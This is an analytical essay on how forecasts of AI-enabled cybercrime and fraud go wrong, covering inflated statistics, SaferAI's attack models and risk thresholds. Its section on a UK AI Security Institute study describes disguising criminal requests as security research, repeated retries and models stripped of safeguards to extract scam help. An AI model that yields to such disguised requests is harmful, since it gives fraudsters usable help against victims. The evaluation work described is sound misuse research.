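The largest growth rates usually start from the smallest numbers. Americans aged 60 and over reported ransomware losses of $43,199 to the FBI in 2024 and $5.6 million in 2025, a rise of about 13,000%. At that rate, their losses would reach $96 billion in 2027, more than four times the losses that victims of all ages reported for all crimes in 2025. The $5.6 million was only 0.07% of all the losses older people reported that year. Their ransomware complaints rose only from 208 to 358, so a few large cases could explain most of the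 increase.

Percentages can also make the smaller of two increases look larger. According to SecurityBrief (2026), FIRST's forecasters attributed this spring's extra CVEs partly to rises of 449% at GitHub and 3,119% at VulnCheck. GitHub's rise added about 3,500 entries to the catalogue and VulnCheck's about 800. Deloitte introduced its $40 billion forecast with a report that deepfake incidents in financial technology had risen by 700% in 2023, but it gave no number of incidents, so the rise could have been from ten to 80.

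Another upward error comes from quoting only the highest scenario. Deloitte's $40 billion, for example, is a third above its base case. Deloitte's later forecast of authorised push payment fraud led with the baseline instead. The highest scenario can also be the more accurate one, as it probably will be for FIRST's 2026 range.

Counting attempts as if they were losses overstates harm because most attempts fail. Phishing and spoofing made up 19% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but only 1% of losses. If AI doubled both these complaints and the resulting losses, total losses would rise by 1%. Counts of software flaws measure harm even less directly. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, and that 126 of these had become published CVEs. Attackers had used 14 of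 the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery by anyone. At that rate, they would have used one or two of the 126.

People also treat total harm as harm from AI, and Deloitte has done this with its own forecast. The Korean version, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, describes the whole rise from $12.3 billion to $40 billion as losses from fraud based on generative AI. Yet its chart legend lists a series that excludes such fraud. This may just be the label for past losses up to 2023. If the series continues to 2027, Deloitte did estimate losses without AI, although its English article describes no such scenario. The gap between that series and the others would then be Deloitte's estimate of what AI adds.

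### Experian's review of its own predictions

Companies that sell protection against fraud have a reason to predict more of it. The credit-reporting company Experian, which also sells fraud detection, made five predictions for 2025. Its subsidiary NeuroID graded them in *Revisiting 2025's biggest fraud predictions* (2026). The last column gives the verdict that NeuroID's evidence supports.

| Prediction | NeuroID's verdict | NeuroID's evidence | Supported verdict |
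|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes make crypto scams bigger and more sophisticated | "Nailed it" | About $17 billion in crypto scam losses, impersonation scams up about 1,400% | Can't tell |
| Long-running romance and investment scams grow and pay off faster | No grade | Losses surged, but scams still took weeks or months | Right about size, wrong about speed |
| Viral "financial hacks" cause large-scale fraud | "Too early to call" | No wave of such hacks | Wrong |
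| AI scales up password attacks on healthcare | "On trend" | 88% of healthcare organisations use generative AI apps, stolen credentials are a top threat | Can't tell |
| Bots that behave like humans slip past defences | "Spot on" | Bots made up 51% of internet traffic, malicious ones 37% | Can't tell |

The $17 billion covers all crypto scams, with or without AI. In the FBI's data for 2025, losses in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency totalled $11.4 billion, and only 6% of that came from complaints that also mentioned AI. AI's true share is probably higher, but the total for all crypto scams is not an estimate of it. The 1,400% figure has no starting number. The 88% is the share of healthcare organisations that use AI themselves, which is weak evidence about their attackers. The bot traffic figures count visits to websites, not money stolen, and they come from a 2025 report that probably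 used data from 2024.

The grade "too early to call" is the oddest, because the prediction was for 2025, the year was over, and NeuroID itself wrote that the wave hadn't come.

None of the five predictions included a number, so almost any increase in fraud could count as a success. After giving its verdict on the bot prediction, NeuroID advised readers to buy behaviour-based detection, which it sells, and invited them to a webinar on Experian's next forecast. That forecast is no easier to check. Gerut (2026), in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, reports that Experian expected 2026 to be a "tipping point" that would force conversations about liability for AI shopping agents. Such conversations are very likely in any year. Deepfake job candidates, which Experian ranked as the second-largest threat for 2026, had already appeared.

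A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't mean the forecast is wrong. Deloitte also advised banks to spend more on fraud prevention, and its forecast of total losses has been fairly accurate so far.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

A forecast can also go wrong because its starting point is too high. Cybersecurity Ventures, for example, built on a $3 trillion figure for something else. The most striking example involving AI is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the business school MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, which said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks.

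The paper got this number by classifying criminal groups rather than individual attacks. It listed eight ransomware groups as AI users and counted all of their attacks. Those groups' attacks in 2024 add up to 2,272, exactly the number that the paper links to AI. Under this method, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks would count as AI-driven.

The evidence that the groups used AI is weak. For four of the eight, Siegel and colleagues cited general advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. For a fifth, Akira, they cited a web page headlined "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the attacks they counted. The best-supported case is probably FunkSec, which the security firm Check Point had described as AI-powered. FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the paper's total.

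The paper's total of 2,811 recorded ransomware events is also incomplete. It is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in another of the paper's tables, so it leaves out every other ransomware gang, and the 80% is the share of eight groups in the attacks of ten. In the FBI's 2025 data, the ten most reported kinds of ransomware made up 57% of incidents. If the paper's ten groups had a similar share, AI-driven attacks by the eight would be at most about 46% of all attacks.

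The paper's counts also give no sign that AI let these groups attack more often. The eight groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, although police action against some of them may have hidden a benefit from AI.

The press repeated the figure, and the headline of TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* included a prediction that the remaining share would fall further in 2025. Security researchers then read the method. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said there was no evidence for them, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also objected that the paper treated Emotet as AI-driven, when he said the malware had been gone for years.

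MIT Sloan took the paper down and, according to Techzine, promised a revised version. Church's article on the school's website, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer refers to the paper, according to an editor's note. Siegel replied to the critics that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That is reasonable, but the paper had presented its 80% figure as a measurement.

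Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints that the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. This is weak evidence against the paper, because victims rarely know how a criminal wrote the software. SoftwareSeni describes a later case of AI-run ransomware, disclosed by the security firm Sysdig in July 2026, in which an AI agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds without human help. That single case doesn't make the 80% figure for 2024 plausible.

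An inflated starting point also distorts later comparisons. Anyone who compared the 80% with IBM's more recent figure, about 25% of malicious breaches, might conclude that criminals were using AI much less.

### What pushes forecasts down

FIRST's model and its June revision both used a baseline from a period when people found nearly all flaws without AI.

Forecasters who suspect a change but can't say when it will come can give it a probability. Suppose FIRST had allowed a one-in-four chance that AI would double the year's count, with the same spread around the doubled figure. The median would have risen by only about 15%, to roughly 69,000. But the forecast chance of 124,000 or more, where 2026 seems to be heading, would have risen from 4% to about 14%. Most of the benefit is in the upper end of the range, which a single-number forecast leaves out.

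People who forecast AI's abilities made a similar mistake by expecting slower progress than occurred. Correcting only that mistake can make a forecast of harm worse. The first virology panel thought an AI able to match experts on the test would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. A forecaster who gave that ability a 20% chance of existing by 2025 would have added 0.24 points, then raised this to the full 1.2 points on learning that it did exist. Yet later forecasters, who could have known the ability existed, gave a median risk no higher than the original baseline. If they were right, the panel's two errors, expecting the ability too late and expecting too much harm from it, had partly cancelled out.

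Some victims can't tell that a criminal used AI, so records undercount AI-related harm. This makes past forecasts look less accurate than they were and gives the next forecaster too low a starting point. The FBI's figures suggest that the undercount varies by crime. Chatbots are well suited to writing phishing messages, but only 0.4% of phishing and spoofing complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. The share was 3.5% for harassment and stalking, where a victim may see a fake image of themselves. Age may matter too, since AI came up in 2.7% of complaints from people under 18 and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 and over. Younger people may be better at noticing AI, though they also suffer different crimes.

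### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

Some forecasts might fail because people believed them and acted in time to prevent the harm. No harm would follow an unfounded warning either, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence beyond the absence of harm.

| Evidence | If precautions prevented the harm | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Many, mostly blocked or exposed | Few |
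| Places that took fewer precautions | More harm | About as little harm |
| After precautions lapse | Harm rises | Little changes |

The first row has an exception, since a warning may also deter people from trying.

British payment fraud fits the middle column fairly well, since banks stopped more unauthorised fraud in 2025 while losses from it fell. The FBI makes a similar claim for Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people while they are being scammed in crypto investment schemes. It estimates that the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. The scams were real rather than false alarms, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have sent. Even if it is right, it is small compared with the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to such scams in 2025 alone.

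The evidence is much weaker for the 2024 US election. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued that deepfakes caused no widespread disruption partly because months of warnings had "largely eliminated the element of surprise". It pointed to tens of thousands of news articles, public service announcements and the work of election officials.

WIRED and the News Literacy Project found few deceptive fakes. If warnings had mainly taught voters to spot fakes, there should have been many that failed. Deterrence could explain the shortage, since campaigns reportedly held back for fear of a backlash, but foreign propagandists have much less reason to fear American voters' disapproval.

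R Street Institute did not compare the US with a place that had prepared less. American publicity can't explain why the Alan Turing Institute found so little effect in European elections, although Europeans had their own warnings. Comparing the 20 US states that R Street counted as having passed restrictions with the other states would be a poor test, because online fakes and news coverage cross state lines.

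R Street gave two other reasons for the quiet election. Deepfakes of famous people were still easy to detect, and Donald Trump's clear win left little room for disputes over the count. The win had nothing to do with preparation, so if it mattered much, the country was partly lucky, and a close election could go differently. Warnings may have helped in 2024, but R Street's evidence is about equally consistent with their having been a false alarm.

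Forecasters can make it easier to tell a wrong forecast from a successful precaution by stating in advance what would happen if nobody acted, and which measure of attempted misuse should rise even if the precautions work. Otherwise, if US fraud losses fall short of $40 billion in 2027, banks can credit their own spending on prevention, sceptics can call the forecast hype, and the total won't show who is right.

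### Whether companies did worse than agencies and academics

Commercial forecasts look worse in the table, but none has a clear final score. The forecasts with the clearest results came from an individual's bet, a non-profit association, research panels and Todd, and some were too high and others too low.

The sample is also far too small to show whether commercial forecasts were too high more often than others. Suppose three of four commercial forecasts had been too high, compared with one of four other forecasts. Even if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in four.

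Selection also makes the comparison harder. Companies publish many forecasts, and the alarming ones are most likely to become famous, so the best-known commercial forecasts would be too high on average even if the rest were accurate. The categories also overlap. Two of the ransomware paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, but the press mostly credited MIT.

Agencies and academics more often published the information needed to check their forecasts, such as FIRST's interval and the NCSC's defined probabilities, though the UK government's projection of deepfakes is an exception.

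## Estimating how much harm AI adds

Nobody can observe the same year both with and without AI, so calculating the uplift requires estimating total losses with AI, total losses without it, or both. Forecasters can build both totals up from the parts of an attack, or start from recorded losses and subtract a guess at what losses would have been without AI.

### Multiplying the parts of an attack

The yearly harm from one type of attack is

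harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Estimating uplift means doing this calculation twice, once without AI and once with it. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups without AI each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 100 successes and $10 million of harm a year. A forecaster expects AI to attract 20 more groups, let each group make 75 attempts, and raise the success rate to 2.5%. The table also shows the results if the true increases are half or double what the forecaster assumed.

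| | Without AI | Half of each increase | Forecast | Double each increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 62.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.25% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Yearly harm | $10 million | $15.5 million | $22.5 million | $42 million |
| Uplift | – | $5.5 million | $12.5 million | $32 million |

Together, increases of 20%, 50% and 25% more than double the harm. Halving all three cuts the uplift by more than half, because the increases compound. If a forecaster could be wrong about each increase by a factor of two in either direction, their uplift estimate could be anywhere from $5.5 million to $32 million.

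Errors in the starting values also change the estimated uplift. If there are really only 50 groups without AI and 60 with it, the uplift falls to $6.25 million, but AI still multiplies harm by 2.25. When the starting values are uncertain, the ratio is safer to quote than the dollar amount.

Dividing the uplift among the three changes is also hard. If each change happened alone, the extra attempts would add $5 million, the higher success rate $2.5 million and the extra groups $2 million, for a total of $9.5 million. The remaining $3 million of the uplift arises only because the changes happen together, and a forecaster could credit it to any of them.

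The formula also treats the factors as independent. People who take up crime only because AI makes it easy are probably less skilled than existing criminals. If the 20 new groups succeeded only 1% of the time, the uplift would be about $10 million instead of $12.5 million. On the other hand, high profits might attract more groups than the forecaster assumed, at least until victims spent more on defence.

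### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

Few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would turn into harm, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The most ambitious attempt is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which the research organisation SaferAI published nine models in December 2025. Each model combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The combinations range from amateurs diverting small companies' invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs.

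SaferAI splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The model of ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies shows how the numbers fit together. Without AI, SaferAI estimates

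10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of nine uncertain probabilities, one for each step, so small errors in them become a large error in the result. If all nine steps were equally hard, each would have a 74% chance of success. If AI raised each chance to 78%, about 10.7% of attacks would succeed, which is two-thirds more.

The other inputs are also rough. SaferAI's plausible range for the number of gangs is one to 40, which alone would put the harm between $10 million and $410 million. SaferAI also assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom, averaging $550,000. One of its sources put the average payment at $2.7 million, and another found that at least 56% of victims paid, though that survey may have covered only each company's worst attack.

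To estimate the same factors with AI, SaferAI linked each one to AI's results on one of two hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. SaferAI asked experts how likely a gang would be to get through a step if its AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Once experts have done this for several difficulty levels, anyone can use a new AI model's test results to look up its estimated harm.

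This link is weak in places. On BountyBench, the best AI that SaferAI knew of had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. SaferAI added up these ranks and treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those. SaferAI also linked Cybench to a victim's decision to pay, on the grounds that the test's cryptography puzzles might reflect how well a gang can encrypt files. It acknowledged that neither test suits this factor.

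SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for the small-company ransomware model, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so much work that SaferAI did it for only one model. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

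The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who overestimates one factor may overestimate the others too. If each of four factors could be half or double the best guess, the total could be roughly a quarter to four times the best guess when the errors are independent, but a sixteenth to 16 times if they all go the same way.

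### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, average harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Estimated harm fell in the models of elite espionage and of ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But SaferAI also noticed that they had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess doesn't change. For quantities such as the ransom, the average in SaferAI's models is

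average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the range without AI is zero to $100 million and the most likely value is $10 million. The average is about $23 million. If an estimator then gives a range of $5 million to $25 million with AI, and a most likely value of $12 million, the average is $13 million. The average has fallen by 44% even though the most likely value has risen by 20%. This effect may explain part of the finding that AI makes elite hackers less dangerous.

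The simulated experts also estimated the small-company ransomware model, with these results.

| AI that the gangs use | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves every task on both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate for the AI of late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million that SaferAI calculated without AI. SaferAI still estimates an uplift because it compares averages, and a few very high results pull the average far above the most likely value. Much of the estimated uplift therefore seems to come from those high results, which are also the hardest to check.

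The human experts expected far more uplift than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as much. If the humans were right, the estimates from the other eight models are probably too low. But human experts are an unreliable standard here, since a panel overestimated how well novices with AI would do in a biology laboratory.

### What anyone has tested

So far, researchers have mostly tested whether AI can stand in for the experts. The most thorough test is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), though Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI paper. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking test and asked five simulated experts, played by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, to predict it from other systems' scores. The predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other systems' average score.

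That is a good result, but predicting a test score from other test scores is much easier than predicting how often a criminal will succeed. The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts. The simulated experts' answers were close to the human experts' on probabilities but often differed on the number of attackers and attempts. Their first ransom estimates were also much lower. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about victims who do pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding by reading the experts' written reasons, and mostly fixed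 it by making the question clearer. In a model that multiplies its estimates together, a mistake like this could make the estimated ransom losses too low by a factor of more than three.

They also found that changing the AI model altered the answers about twice as much as changing the expert it was simulating. SaferAI's five simulated experts all ran on one model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

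None of this shows that the estimates of harm are right. Murray and colleagues, who describe SaferAI's method, write that extensive use in cybersecurity has validated it, but using it on nine scenarios shows only that it can produce estimates. They also acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly attributable to AI, which makes the models hard to test.

Recorded totals can at least show that some results are implausible. SaferAI's high estimate for the ransoms these gangs would collect with the AI of late 2025 is $374 million a year. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms worldwide for 2025, so one type of gang would have collected almost half of all traced payments, which seems too high even though Chainalysis misses some payments. SaferAI's most likely figure, $20 million, is only about 2% of the total, so the total doesn't rule it out. A more precise test would need a record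 of ransoms by size of gang and size of victim, and none seems to exist.

The models also leave out any response from defenders, because SaferAI expected attackers to adopt AI faster. This omission probably makes the estimates too high for later years. SaferAI presents the figures as illustrations of the method and advises against treating them as forecasts.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

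*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using similar models to decide when an AI system's risk becomes unacceptable. The proposed models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but to estimate yearly losses in dollars from test scores. Jackson and colleagues want to combine more kinds of evidence and update the network as new evidence arrives. They use phishing as their worked example.

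A network with only two variables is enough to show how updating works. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has made phishing much more effective. If it has, the analyst expects a 60% chance that reported phishing losses will rise by more than half this year, and otherwise a 20% chance. If losses do rise that much, the probability that AI has made phishing much more effective becomes

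(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

The answer is only as accurate as the 60% and 20% figures, which still come from someone's judgement. But two analysts who disagree about the answer can see which figure they disagree about.

Existing thresholds often don't allow this. In the company policies Jackson and colleagues compare, Anthropic's threshold was an ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, which leaves open how much is significant. Magic, which develops AI for programming, was more specific. One of its tests was whether AI would make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break into critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues don't set a threshold of their own, so their proposal has not yet produced a forecast that anyone could score.

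Their paper also includes a number that is easy to mistake for uplift. In 2025 Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. But a state that employs many hackers might have carried out much of the campaign without AI, only more slowly or at greater cost.

### Measuring how much help AI gives to fraudsters

SaferAI's models assume that criminals can use an AI model's full capabilities without being refused. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much help models actually give. The researchers wrote series of requests for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each series had 12 requests, two for each of six stages from planning to expanding the scam.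 Some stated the criminal purpose openly, while others disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation.

The researchers ran 20,088 such tests on 14 models. Another AI model graded each response from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales developed with police and policy experts. One scale measured whether a criminal could use the response directly, and the other measured whether it went beyond what a web search would provide.

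| Result | Directly usable | Beyond a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded 1 or 2 (little or no help) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Responses graded 4 or more, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Responses graded 4 or more, models altered to remove safeguards | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues concluded that text models provide relatively little uplift unless someone makes an extensive effort to get around their safeguards. But the average over all models is probably the wrong figure for estimating harm, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model, and anyone can download models without safeguards. Criminals can also keep trying. If each response had an independent 5.6% chance of being usable, 20 tries would produce at least one usable response 68% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that refuses once is likely to refuse again.

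The grades also measure help rather than harm, so they don't show whether a ready-to-send message would raise a scammer's success rate a lot or not at all. The tests covered only text, so they left out cloned voices and fake video. The web-search comparison relied on experts' views of what a search would provide rather than on people doing the searches.

Studies of people are better evidence for the chance of success. They include the biology trials and, in hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Even a perfect study would supply only part of the formula, because researchers can't learn from volunteers how many people AI would draw into crime or how often they would attack.

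### Starting from recorded losses

The alternative is to take total losses and subtract what they would have been without AI. This avoids guessing the number of gangs, but it requires a total accurate enough for AI's effect to show, and global totals aren't that accurate. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion, which would reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need more safeguards. Yet that increase would be far smaller than the uncertainty in the total, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that nobody could detect it directly.

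The FBI's yearly totals provide a better record of American fraud. The table takes four of the trends used as benchmarks for Deloitte's forecast and subtracts each trend's figure for 2025 from the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing that year.

| Assumption about losses without AI | Losses in 2025 without AI | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through 2019 and 2023 | $17.0 billion | +$3.9 billion |
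| Growth rate of 2022–2023 continues | $18.4 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Growth rate of 2021–2023 continues | $22.6 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Growth rate of 2019–2023 continues | $23.6 billion | −$2.7 billion |

The first and last rows use the same two years of data and differ only in how they assume losses grow. AI seems to have added $3.9 billion in losses if they grow by the same number of dollars each year, but to have prevented $2.7 billion if they grow by the same percentage.

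The apparent uplift is positive if losses without AI would have grown by less than 29% a year after 2023, and negative if they would have grown faster. Each percentage point of assumed growth changes the estimate by about $0.3 billion. An error of three points would therefore be larger than the $893 million in total losses that the FBI labelled AI-related in 2025, and nobody can predict the growth of fraud that precisely.

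Even with the right trend, the difference would combine AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed after 2023, such as the price of cryptocurrency, the number of people working in scam compounds and the share of victims who file complaints. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 10% to 12%, that alone would account for about $3.5 billion of the 2025 total, which is most of the $3.9 billion in the first row. A negative result could mean that banks' use of AI prevented more fraud than criminals' use of it caused, or only that losses could not keep growing by 37% a year.

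A comparison group can replace the trend, but only if it is well chosen. Deloitte thought business email compromise was especially exposed to AI, so someone might compare it with all other reported crime. Losses from other crimes rose by 87% between 2023 and 2025. If losses from business email compromise had grown as fast, they would have reached $5.5 billion in 2025, but they were only $3.0 billion. The $2.5 billion gap probably arose because investment scams surged for other reasons, not because AI prevented email fraud. Criminals also use AI in investment scams, so the comparison group is itself affected by AI.

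Comparing countries by language might work better. Before chatbots, many foreign scammers could write passable English, but few could write convincing Finnish or Hungarian. If AI translation matters a lot, fraud by foreign groups should have grown faster after 2022 in countries with less widely spoken languages than in English-speaking ones. Differences in banking rules and reporting would still complicate the result, but this test has the advantage that AI improved scammers' command of the local language more in some countries than in others.

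Total reported losses are more useful for ruling out large estimates. If a model built from the parts of an attack implied that AI added $15 billion to the losses Americans reported in 2025, losses without AI would have been $5.9 billion, less than half of what victims reported in 2023. Unless the modeller could explain that drop, the estimate would be too high. Estimates of $1 billion and zero would both pass this test.

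### What a checkable forecast should state

A forecaster can avoid most of the problems in the best-known forecasts by writing down eight things in advance. The table gives an example of each for an invented forecast.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Losses from all crimes that victims report to IC3, in dollars without adjusting for inflation |
| Record | The total in the FBI's annual report, as first published |
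| Date | Calendar year 2027, which the FBI should report in spring 2028 |
| Interval | Median of $31 billion, 90% interval from $22 billion to $44 billion |
| Trend benchmark | $34.9 billion, if losses grow as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025 |
| AI share | AI adds $2 billion, 90% interval from −$1 billion to $7 billion, compared with a world where criminals have no generative AI but banks do |
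| Expected defence | Banks block 20% more attempted fraud than in 2025, and no new law makes them refund victims |
| Revision dates | May 2027, after the FBI publishes its total for 2026 |

The first three rows specify which number will be used to judge the forecast. The interval lets readers work out the chance of other outcomes. If the uncertainty is symmetric in proportional terms, this forecast implies about an 11% chance that losses will reach $40 billion or more, the figure in Deloitte's headline. Comparing the forecast with the trend benchmark shows what the forecaster's judgement adds. Here the forecaster expects growth to slow, and the forecast will be more accurate than the trend if losses are below about $33 billion.

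The AI share needs its own row because the FBI's total can't be used to check it. Losses of exactly $31 billion would be consistent with AI adding $7 billion or adding nothing. The forecaster should explain how they estimated the share and what evidence would change it, such as a trial in which AI didn't make scammers' messages more effective. The interval can reasonably include negative values if AI might have reduced losses overall.

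Forecasters who state what defence they expect make it easier to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. They should also say what happens to the forecast if an assumption fails, for example that a new refund law would void it.

Fixed revision dates stop a forecaster from quietly changing the number when it starts to look wrong. Every version should stay public and get its own score, because a forecast made in May 2027 can be based on a year of data that wasn't available for the original. If only the last revision is scored, a forecaster who revises will look better than one who made a single forecast two years ahead, even if the second forecaster has better judgement.
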